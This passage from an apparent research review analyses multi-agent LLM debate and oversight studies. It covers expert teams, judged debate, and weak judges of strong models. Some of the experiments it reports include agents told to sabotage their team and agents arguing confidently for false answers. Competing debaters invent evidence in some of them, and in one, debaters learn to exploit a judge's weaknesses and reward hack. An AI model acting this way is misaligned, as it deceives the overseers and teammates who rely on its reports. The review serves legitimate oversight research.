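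Agents may also keep their conclusions to themselves. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each agent gives a private answer and a public one, and decides whether to share one of its documents. As the title indicates, discussion helps less when agents publicly go along with an answer they privately reject. Their peers then have less reason to suspect that someone has different evidence.

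In a hidden-profile task, the group needs what the agent with unusual information knows, whereas in Becker and colleagues' debates the group would have done better to ignore that agent. A peer without access to the source can't easily tell which situation it is in.

### Making agents more sceptical

Anthropic also tested how well models notice unreliable information. An agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. An agent can therefore detect a false premise without access to its source if other reports cover the same facts.

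Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical would reduce this gullibility but worsen the hidden-profile failures, because agents would also reject a lone peer with decisive evidence. This is plausible, but Anthropic reports no experiment in which it made agents more sceptical and measured both effects.

A similar trade-off appears in *When to Trust Context* (2025), which uses judged debate to decide whether to rely on a supplied passage. Longer debates made GPT-4o trust the passage more, whether or not it was accurate. As the debate went from one round to five, the model's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 96.0% when the passage was accurate but fell from 57.3% to 45.3% when it contained false information.

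As a simpler compromise, Becker and colleagues added a sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that any extra information might be unreliable and telling agents to check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine cases, by up to 18 points. When only one agent had read it, the warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on WinoGrande and, for GPT-OSS, on ETHICS. When the passage was true or absent, the changes in accuracy ranged from −6 to +3 points, and none was significant. Adding a separate agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy.

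The warning did little harm, but it may do more in hidden-profile tasks. Agents can often check a claim about ethics or common sense against what they know, but they can't check that way whether a truck has reported a fire in the tunnel. An agent that follows the same instruction might therefore dismiss a fact that the group needs.

Li and colleagues tested a related change by encouraging disagreement. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents never reached a correct majority under the two conflict-oriented prompts. Telling only one of the four agents to oppose the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, apparently by stopping the group from agreeing too early, but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. The opposing agent made up only a quarter of the group, so its own wrong answers can't account for a drop of 58 points. Its objections must also have made the other three agents less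 accurate.

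## Teams that are told who the expert is

In the hidden-profile tasks, agents didn't know which of their peers held the decisive facts. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling a team who its expert is solves this problem. They concluded that it doesn't, because agents compromise with the expert instead of deferring to it. Their ranking experiments support this fairly well. On standard benchmarks, teams do better than the paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 41.1%, suggests.

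In each experiment, four agents first answer alone. They then state their answers and hold four rounds of open discussion, with no assigned roles and a new random speaking order each time. Every agent sees everything said so far. Each agent then gives a final answer alone, and the majority answer becomes the team's, with ties broken at random.

Three of the tasks come from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival, a crew has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by how much they would help it survive. Lost at Sea is the same exercise after a yacht fire. The correct rankings come from NASA and the US Coast Guard. Student Body President is a hidden-profile task in which the team ranks four candidates. The agents were four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, four of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each.

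The researchers created an expert by giving one agent either the official reasoning about each item's usefulness or all the hidden facts about the candidates. They measured a ranking's error by adding up how many places each item is from its correct position, so an item in third place that belongs first adds two. For 15 items, the worst possible error is 112 and a random ranking averages about 75. Working alone, the expert still had an error of 15 to 21 on the survival tasks.

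### Finding the expert and using what it knows

A team can fall short of its expert because it doesn't recognise which agent knows most, or because it recognises the expert but doesn't use its knowledge. Pappu and colleagues separated these failures by running each task with and without an announcement of who the expert was. In terms of error,

identification gap = error without the announcement − error with it

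use gap = error with the announcement − error of the expert alone

The two gaps add up to the team's shortfall. If telling the team who the expert is reduced its error to the expert's level, the team's problem would have been failing to identify the expert, whereas if its error didn't change, the problem would be failing to use what the expert knows.

The announcement was forceful. It told the agents which of them had the most accurate ranking and instructed them to adopt that ranking whole, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid compromising or averaging. These are the average errors:

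| Task | Expert alone | Team that doesn't know the expert | Team that knows the expert | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

On the Moon task, the team's error was 78.7% above the expert's without the announcement and 81.8% above it with one. These figures are effectively the same, given standard errors of about 12 points. The average errors in the table give a smaller excess, around 70%, presumably because a run with a very accurate expert produces a very large percentage. By either measure, the identification gap was close to zero and nearly all of the shortfall was a use gap. The same was true of Lost at Sea, where the excess was 55.6% without the announcement and 58.6% with it.

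The result was different on Student Body President, where announcing the expert cut the teams' error by a quarter. Teams that didn't know who the expert was did worse than chance, since a random order of the four candidates has an average error of 5. An announcement helped about as much when the researchers gave each agent the hidden facts about one candidate and told the team which agent knew about which candidate. The error then fell from 5.0 to 3.8, not far above the 2.6 of a single agent with all the facts. So part of the teams' difficulty on this task was not knowing whom to trust.

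The last column of the table shows that when all four agents had the expert's information, the team did about as well as a single expert, so discussion alone doesn't make a ranking worse. Teams fell short of the expert only when the other three agents knew less.

The expert may have kept its correct positions and been outvoted by the three non-experts, since it has only one vote in four. The use gap therefore mixes errors that the expert adopted with the ordinary loss from voting with weaker agents, which accounted for much of the damage in Wynn and colleagues' groups. The team's error can't show how much each contributed.

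Pappu and colleagues also used an automatic search to find a better announcement. On the Moon task, the best announcement reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert in those runs. It stated that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is deliberation, not the wording of the prompt. But the new wording closed two-thirds of the gap between the team and the expert, so these agents could use an expert's ranking when strongly instructed to copy it.

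A team that copies its expert doesn't need discussion, and it is only as good as the agent it copies. Qu and colleagues warn that a label such as "expert" is unreliable without evidence behind it, such as a good record on similar questions. In *Belief in Authority* (2026), which used the ChatEval system, agents with expert roles held their positions while agents playing members of the public moved towards them. The role labels caused this effect, not what the agents said. Pappu and colleagues always named the agent with the best information on the ranking tasks, so their experiment doesn't show how much deference would harm a team's results if the wrong agent were named.

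### Why the gap grows with the team

The researchers repeated the ranking tasks with teams of two, four and eight agents, each with only one expert. Larger teams fell further behind the expert on all three tasks. The correlation between team size and the gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.46 when the team didn't know who the expert was and from 0.42 to 0.59 when it did.

Pappu and colleagues suggest that each additional agent adds pressure to compromise, and that larger teams find it harder to coordinate. The gap between the team and its expert would grow even without these effects. Suppose the expert's ranking has an error of 15, each non-expert's has an error of 35, and the team adopts the ranking of a randomly chosen member. Its expected error is 25 with two agents, 30 with four and 32.5 with eight, because the expert's share of the team shrinks from a half to an eighth, as in the counting model's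 averaging. According to a formula in *When Agents Disagree* (2026), adding a below-average member helps only if the team is good enough at picking its best answer to make up for the lower average.

### How compromise enters the discussion

Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the agents' turns in about 30 transcripts per task, all from teams that knew who the expert was. The model labeled only turns in which agents disagreed about the expert's ranking. The labels recorded whether a non-expert deferred to the expert or proposed a middle position, and whether the expert held its position or accommodated the others. Two people checked 50 of the discussions and agreed with the model's labels 94% of the time.

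In one exchange from the Moon task, a non-expert wanted to move a portable heating unit up to seventh place because of the extreme temperatures on the lunar surface. The expert refused, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another non-expert said both sides had a point and proposed eighth place. This compromise treated the expert's position as one preference among several, even though nobody had answered the specific reasons behind it.

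A compromise like this can add a lot to a team's error. Suppose the heating unit belongs in 13th place and the rest of the ranking is correct. Moving it to eighth puts it five places out and pushes five other items down one place each, which adds ten to the error, roughly the team's average shortfall on the Moon task.

Experts also made concessions. In a discussion of the Lost at Sea ranking task, a non-expert objected that a small radio had no immediate survival value, and the expert agreed to move it from fourth place to sixth.

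The table shows how the number of turns of each type correlated with the team's shortfall. A positive number means teams with more turns of that type fell further behind their expert.

| Behavior | Moon | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert defers | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-expert proposes a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert holds its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
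| Expert accommodates the others | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Teams did worse when non-experts proposed compromises and when experts accommodated them. The correlations are clear on two tasks, except the one for the expert's persistence on the Moon task. On Lost at Sea, none of the correlations is statistically significant, and the shortfall was slightly larger when the expert persisted more.

These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the losses. A team whose members start far from the expert has more to compromise about and also more error to remove. The transcripts also combine teams of Haiku, teams of GPT-4o-mini and mixed teams, so if one model both compromises more and ranks items worse, the correlations would appear even if compromise did no harm. Still, the heating-unit example shows how compromise can lead directly to error, because any position between a right one and a wrong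 one is also wrong.

This kind of compromise is possible only when a plausible answer lies between the ones proposed. In the venue problem, a compromise between 10 and 8 guests would be 9, which neither equation supports, and an agent choosing between options B and D has no intermediate option. The researchers coded only the ranking discussions, so compromise doesn't readily explain losses on multiple-choice questions or mathematics.

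### What the benchmark losses measure

Pappu and colleagues then tested stronger models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Four of these (MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500) appeared in earlier experiments, and the fifth was Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Each team had four models of unequal ability. The best member was GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro and HLE, Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, o4-mini on GPQA Diamond and GPT-4o-mini on MATH-500.

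The reported losses of 6.3% to 41.1% are relative to an ideal team that is correct whenever at least one member is. On HLE, this ideal scores 47.5%, although GPT-5 scored 29% and no other member exceeded 15%. The actual team scored 28%, which is 41.1% below the ideal but only one percentage point below GPT-5.

No real team could reach this ideal reliably, because it requires knowing the answers. It also gives credit for lucky guesses. If four agents guess independently on a four-option question, at least one is right 68% of the time, but no one could tell from their reasoning which one.

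These are the accuracies in percent:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Vote without discussion | Team that doesn't know the expert | Team that knows the expert | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 73 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 44 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| HLE | 29.0 | 14 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

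Without help, the teams scored 0.5 to 2 points below their best model on four benchmarks. With 100 questions, each team's score has a standard error of three to five points, so these differences could be due to chance. On MATH-500, however, the team trailed GPT-4o-mini by 10.5 points. Two of its four members, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, solved fewer than 40% of the problems alone.

Discussion also scored higher than a plain vote on all five benchmarks, by 2 to 14 points. On HLE, GPT-5's team would have lost 15 points by voting with three weaker models, and discussion recovered 14 of them. The weaker agents were probably adopting GPT-5's correct answers, much as Llama-70B adopted GPT-OSS's. On MATH-500, discussion recovered only 2 of the 12.5 points lost through voting. Du and colleagues' standard protocol did better there, reaching 70% with the same models.

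Pappu and colleagues calculated the 41.1% shortfall from the ideal for teams that didn't know who the expert was, though their abstract and conclusion attribute it to teams that did. Teams that knew fell short by between 3.7% and 24.2%. They beat the best single model on GPQA Diamond (83 to 78), SimpleQA (60 to 52) and HLE (36 to 29), and roughly equalled it on the other two benchmarks.

This doesn't mean that a real team would outperform its best member. The researchers used the known answers to choose an expert for each question, so they named a correct agent whenever there was one. A model working alone had no such help. For SimpleQA, the researchers even told the agents that the expert's first answer was known to be correct.

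The results do weaken the claim that the main problem is using an expert and not finding one. Applying the same two gaps to the benchmarks gives:

| Benchmark | Identification gap | Use gap |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0 | 5.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7 | 5.8 |
| SimpleQA | 9 | 2.3 |
| HLE | 8 | 11.5 |
| MATH-500 | 12 | 4.0 |

On average, the identification gap is 7.2 points and the use gap is 5.9. The two survival tasks, where telling teams who the expert was made almost no difference, therefore predict the benchmark results poorly. The results still support the narrower claim that unaided teams miss many correct answers that one of their members has. "Holding experts back" describes the ranking tasks, with two small models, better than GPT-5 on HLE.

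Other experiments also found mixed results when agents were given information about their peers. Kasprova and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, told agents how sycophantic each of their peers tended to be, and the accuracy of the discussions rose by 10.5 points. Tak and colleagues showed agents a confidence rating for each peer, based on that peer's true score, but even this perfect signal helped only modestly. Agents can't easily produce a good signal themselves. In the same experiments, agents with wrong answers made more urgent requests to speak than agents with right ones.

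Pappu and colleagues tested no people themselves, but they contrast their teams with human teams in earlier psychological studies, which matched a known expert's performance. Human groups have similar trouble when nobody tells them who the expert is. In 47.8% of the 500 human chats that Tak and colleagues analysed, the group's average score ended below its best member's starting score.

### When compromise blunts a saboteur

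A team that dilutes its expert's influence may also dilute the influence of an agent that means harm. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team perform worse, while no other agent had special information. On both survival tasks, and in teams of different sizes, the saboteur raised the team's error very little.

Averaging can filter out a single bad ranking completely. Suppose three agents put every item in its correct place, r, while the saboteur reverses the list and puts the same item in place 16 − r. The item's average position is then

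(3r + 16 − r) / 4 = r/2 + 4

An item's average position rises with r, so sorting by that average restores the correct order. When an expert faces three agents that share a mistaken order, the same averaging pulls the result toward the mistaken order.

The evidence for this protection is weak, since the researchers ran each condition only three times. The worst possible ranking is also easy to reject, because it puts the most vital items last and these models could rank the items reasonably well on their own. A saboteur that defended a mostly sensible ranking might do more damage.

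Compromise offers less protection on questions with one right answer. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that an agent arguing persuasively for a wrong answer to such questions usually lowered the group's accuracy. GPT-4o was the most resistant. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports larger losses when there are more opposing agents, or when those agents are more capable or argue at greater length.

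A team can also do worse when it has to act before it has fully discussed a problem. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, had four copies of GPT-5.4 mini prepare soups in a real-time cooking game. One of them sometimes left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, and the team served fewer soups. The others nearly always identified this agent eventually, but when they named it, they seldom explained in the same message what had gone wrong. Prompting the agents to look for a troublemaker helped against this agent, but it cut the output of teams that had no troublemaker by 37.5%.

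Pappu and colleagues suspect that agents compromise because developers train models to be helpful and agreeable. They present this as untested, since they didn't compare the models with their base versions, which have learned only to predict text. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) made that comparison for a related behavior. They showed small models from four families wrong answers from simulated peers, on questions that both versions of a model had answered correctly alone. The base versions adopted the wrong answer at least as often as the fully trained ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, so a model can follow its peers without any training in agreeableness. Such training could still encourage agents to propose a middle position to an expert, which is a different behavior from adopting a wrong answer.

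## Assigned sides and a judge: whether this form of debate protects the answer

When agents may revise their answers, they can abandon a correct one because they are persuaded or, as in the expert teams, because they compromise. Judged debate is meant to prevent both. Each debater defends its assigned answer to the end, and a judge picks one of the two. In the venue problem, however forcefully B argues for 8 guests, A keeps arguing for 10 and can point out in every round that B left out the food.

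The judge can still get the answer wrong. If the judge also overlooks the food, or finds B's true remark about the fixed fee more convincing, the final answer is 8 even though no debater changed its answer. Debaters also don't always defend their assigned side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that models assigned a wrong answer often conceded, probably because their training had encouraged honesty. When they concede, a judge can be right every time without being able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

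### Judges who couldn't read the text

To make concessions rarer, Khan and colleagues used questions about long science-fiction stories, where a debater can usually find a passage that seems to support a wrong answer. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw only their arguments, not the story. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

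For comparison, the judge either answered without help or questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debaters and advisers were versions of GPT-4-Turbo that wrote 16 drafts of each argument and used the one a second model found most persuasive. The judges' accuracies, in percent, were:

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
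| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

A judge model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between knowing nothing and knowing everything.

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made it less accurate. Better drafting helps both sides of a debate, but the side with the correct answer has better passages to quote. When a lone adviser argues for the wrong answer, no opponent quotes the passages it leaves out.

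Much of the protection came from the quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them and kept the arguments, the judge model became less accurate. When they removed the arguments and kept the quotations, it was more accurate than with both, so the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. In two-thirds of those debates, the correct debater had made poor use of the available evidence, so a debater can lose even if it never abandons the correct answer.

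### When the judge has the same information

When the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, the judge has an obvious reason to listen to them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps when there is no hidden text. They used nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters and four models as judges. On the three tasks with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, answered better with debate than unaided, though letting the judge read the article worked even better.

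On five text-only tasks, including mathematics and logic, where no information was hidden from the judge, the result depended on which model judged. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than without it, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Similarly, when Khan and colleagues had earlier had GPT-4 judge its own debates on ten standard benchmarks, debate beat ordinary prompting only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Debate did beat a single adviser in Kenton and colleagues' tests, but they acknowledge that the adviser was a weak competitor because it was wrong half the time.

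They also analysed debates in which one side defended the answer Gemini would have chosen itself and the opponent defended the other answer. Judges caught Gemini's wrong choices much more often than when a lone adviser defended them, but they also rejected more of its correct ones. On the text-only tasks without an article, Gemini had chosen correctly 84% of the time. If an opponent makes the judge reject an extra 5% of those correct choices, the judge must catch an extra 26% of the wrong ones to compensate. The same arithmetic makes a strong agent vulnerable in peer debate.

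Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge if nothing is hidden from it. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second copy, the critic, decided whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by always giving the same verdict.

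Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, though one of these gained only 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs gained nothing measurable. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and once a critic had spoken, the judge checked much less and tended to summarise the critic's disagreement instead. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, and especially because the three successful ones were also the most capable.

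Most of the benefit came from a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points in how often judges accepted wrong solutions. They rejected about as many correct ones as before. The critic in this design wasn't assigned a side, so the benefit doesn't depend on making a model argue for a claim it would otherwise label false.

Whatever protection this form of debate gives doesn't seem to depend on a long exchange either. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one turn and three. In Khan and colleagues' debates, extra rounds didn't help strong judges and made weak ones less accurate. An independent objection may help more than the argument that follows it.

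### How judges go wrong

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were on logic puzzles, and the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use it. The other 12 debates were on TruthfulQA, where six questions were ambiguous enough for the wrong side to defend a reading that favoured its answer.

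Khan and colleagues found that judge models preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. The models sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to, and could change their verdict when the two answers swapped places. They were also overconfident, whereas human judges of the same debates were underconfident.

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested debates in which only one side tries to persuade. One agent received the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question and explained it neutrally. A second defended a false answer in emotional terms, without admitting any doubt. The two could not reply to each other, and a third copy of the same model judged. One question was which founding club of the Spanish football league plays in white and black and has a name beginning with "Real". The correct answer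 is Real Unión, but the second agent had to argue for "the legendary club, Real Madrid".

The researchers weighted each mistake by how sure the judge was, combining its stated confidence with the probability it assigned to its verdict:

weighted error rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

If a judge is wrong on two questions with 0.9 confidence and right on eight with 0.6 confidence, its error rate is 20%, but weighting each answer by confidence raises it to 27%.

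All five models (3 to 14 billion parameters) sometimes sided with the falsehood, often confidently. For most of them, the weighted rate of these errors was lowest when the limit on answers was 90 to 120 words. Very short answers may leave out facts the judge needs, while long ones give the persuasive agent more room to argue.

Agarwal and Khanna never test the false answer without the forceful style, so they can't separate judges that persuasion misled from judges that already believed the misconception. The correct side also had no chance to rebut the false claim, and rebuttal is the protection that judged debate is supposed to offer. Their result is therefore better evidence about a judge reading a neutral source beside a confident false one than about a debate between two committed opponents.

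### People and newer models as judges

The most recent large comparison is Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. These are some of their accuracies, in percent:

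| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. People gained the most, but about half of them held a false general belief about the topic, and as a group they started below the 50% that guessing would give. They would have gained almost nine points by guessing the second time. The people who questioned a single adviser didn't improve, but they started at 51.3%, so guessing would not have helped them.

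Most of the models were already right on more than four-fifths of the questions, so they had more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. The title's contrast between people and models therefore partly reflects a difference in starting accuracy. That difference doesn't explain why Gemma fell from well above chance to slightly below it.

A judge's existing belief can also affect how it judges a debate. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. With the same kind of instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

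Using several judges can bring back the problems of peer debate if the judges confer. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts after reading a debate, with some copies instructed to hold a true belief and others a false one. A judge that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. When the panel had to reach consensus, discussion lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, compared with 53.8% for panels that voted without discussion. Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In these panels, lone and minority judges moved towards the right answer more often than away from it.

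All of these experiments prompted models to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train them through debate. Carro and colleagues review several attempts at such training, including two from 2026. In one, training on a weaker judge's verdicts improved a model's mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The other, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gives what they call the first evidence that debate makes models less prone to reward hacking (earning high marks without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on another model's feedback does.

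As of late 2026, judged debate has helped most reliably when the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks and can prove it is genuine. Without such evidence, the benefit varies from judge to judge.

### Competing, agreeing and collaborating

Chen and colleagues compared judged debate with peer debate, using a task in which nothing was hidden. Two models had to decide whether a response by GPT-4 contained an error, for example whether a maths problem it had written met a list of requirements. About 62% of the 420 responses contained an error.

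In the competitive version, one debater argued that the response had an error, the other argued that it didn't, and a copy of the first debater's model acted as judge. In the consensus version, the models followed Du and colleagues' protocol, revising towards agreement. Competing debaters misrepresented the requirements, invented evidence and made overconfident claims, such as calling a response "fundamentally flawed". Consensus-seeking debaters mostly repeated each other.

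Chen and colleagues scored the methods with F2, which counts a missed error four times as heavily as a false alarm. The scores are averages over ten runs, with the judge's model listed first. The last column shows results for the collaborative protocol they designed to replace the other two.

| Pair | Stronger model alone | Weaker model alone | Competition | Consensus | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
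| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 77.3 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 62.4 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 62.4 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competition did worse than the weaker model alone in every pair. This was partly because the competitive debates covered every response, including those on which both models had agreed from the start, so one model had to attack a verdict that both had held. Limiting competition to disagreements raised its scores, but they were still lower than those for collaboration. The same two models also scored nine points higher with Llama as judge than with GPT-4o-mini.

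The paper says consensus ends close to the average of the two models because the stronger one gives up correct judgments to reach agreement. GPT-4o-mini did lose four points when paired with Mistral, but the pair still finished five points above the two models' average, and Llama lost nothing when paired with Mistral. However, when the two models disagreed, which one prevailed had little to do with which was right.

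### A game in which messages can be worthless

Chen and colleagues explain the failures with a model in which the judge weighs evidence perfectly. Let Y be 1 if the response has an error and 0 if it doesn't, and let X be the debaters' opening reasoning. After reading messages a and b from the two debaters, the judge's belief in an error is

log-odds after debate = log-odds given X + ℓ(a) + ℓ(b)

where ℓ(m) = log [P(m | Y = 1, X) / P(m | Y = 0, X)]

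A debater's message helps the judge decide whether a response has an error only if the message is more likely in one case than the other. If a debater calls a response "fundamentally flawed" 90% of the time whether or not it has an error, the criticism leaves the odds of an error unchanged (0.9/0.9 = 1). If a debater can produce a genuine quotation that contradicts the response in 80% of the cases with an error and 20% of those without, the quotation multiplies the odds by four (0.8/0.2 = 4).

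Competing debaters are rewarded only for winning, so they may send the same kinds of message whatever the truth is. The judge then does best to ignore the messages, and once it does, neither debater can gain by changing them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst equilibrium of a competitive debate, a perfect judge does no better than it would with the opening reasoning alone.

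This worst-case result means that competition doesn't guarantee an improvement. The paper points out that this is compatible with the informative debates reported by Khan et al. and Kenton et al. The theorem also can't explain why competition made the measured scores worse. A perfect judge could always ignore the debate, so the losses require a judge that misleading arguments can sway.

Consensus fails differently in the model, because only points both debaters accept reach the final decision. If A mentions the cost of food in the venue problem and B rejects the point, the shared account leaves it out. A perfect judge can't do better with less information, and it does worse if the omitted disagreement would have changed its verdict.

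If debaters instead want to inform a perfect judge, their messages can only help. The paper therefore ranks collaboration first, consensus second and competition last. But it evaluates competition by its worst equilibrium and the other two by their best, so the definitions partly determine the ranking. The model also assumes that collaborating debaters want to be informative, and prompting them to be informative doesn't ensure this.

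### What the collaborative protocol adds

The collaborative protocol keeps the judge and the two sides but changes the instructions. The models debate only if their initial answers differ. Each debater then defends its side while looking for points the other has missed. It proposes two to four checks that could settle the question and applies them to both sides. Software compares the debater's quotations with the source. The debater must also state its opponent's strongest correct point, name one way its own argument could be wrong, and give a confidence estimate.

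Over ten runs, this scored 2.6, 2.1 and 2.5 points higher than the stronger model alone in three of the four pairs. In the fourth, which paired GPT-4o-mini with the much weaker Mistral-Small, it scored 1.5 points lower. In single runs with DeepSeek-R1 as the second debater, the pair with Llama scored 3.0 points higher than the stronger model, and the pair with GPT-4o-mini showed no gain.

These gains depend heavily on how F2 counts mistakes. The paper doesn't list how many errors each method caught, but its F1 and F2 scores are enough to work that out. For a single run with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, the totals over all three kinds of response are:

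| Method | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 228 | 121 |
| Llama-3.1-70B alone | 226 | 117 |
| Competition | 141 | 63 |
| Consensus | 239 | 130 |
| Collaboration | 245 | 138 |

Collaboration caught 17 more errors than GPT-4o-mini alone but also raised 17 more false alarms, so the number of correct verdicts didn't change. The F2 score still rose from 82.2 to 86.3. That is a benefit where a missed error does serious harm, but labelling every response as faulty would score about 89, higher than any model or protocol in the comparison. Competition produced 29 fewer correct verdicts than GPT-4o-mini alone, about 7% of the responses, because its judge overlooked many errors. This loss is much smaller than you would expect from the 26-point fall in F2.

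The collaborative protocol's safeguards also contributed little. Removing the quotation checks, confidence estimates and self-criticism together lowered F2 by only 0.6 points with Llama as judge. Most of the protocol's advantage over competition must therefore come from its remaining instructions and from skipping debates when the models agree.

The two debaters also need to be different models. When both were copies of GPT-4o-mini, collaboration scored 80.9, below the 82.2 of one copy working alone. With the much weaker Mistral-7B judging the same debaters, the score fell to 74.4.

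## What failed debates look like, and attempts to detect and prevent the failure

Most of the experiments so far compared answers before and after an exchange. Other researchers have read the transcripts of debates that ended in a wrong answer to see what happened. In most of these failures, no agent seems to have had the correct answer at the start, and harmful flips explain only a minority.

*M3MAD-Bench* sorted 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents reinforced each other's wrong assumptions, which the paper calls collective delusion. In 17, a correct answer came up during the debate but the final selection missed it. In the other 18, either a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus or the discussion broke down through repetition or formatting problems, so at most 18% of the failures came from correct agents giving in.

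These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often debate misleads an agent. If A switches from 10 to 8 in the venue problem but its two peers keep answering 10, the group is still right and the debate isn't in the sample. The exchange may also have caused fewer of these failures than the word "delusion" suggests, since three agents that misread a question in the same way would probably have been wrong without talking. On the benchmark's seven text datasets, debate's average score ranged from 0.2 points below to 1.3 points above that of a vote among five independent answers, depending on the model, so the exchange had little net effect.

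Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran many more debates, 7,300 in all, on subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming, mostly with groups of three, five or seven open models. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers classified the 3,211 that lasted more than one round. Language models assigned the labels, often several per debate, and agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 200.

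Agents failed to correct an error in 94.9% of the failed debates. A high rate is expected, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has by definition failed to correct it. More specific errors included keeping a wrong interpretation of the problem, in 62.1% of these debates, and agreeing too early, in 59.6%.

The starting answers are more revealing. The table gives percentages of all debates, including successful ones.

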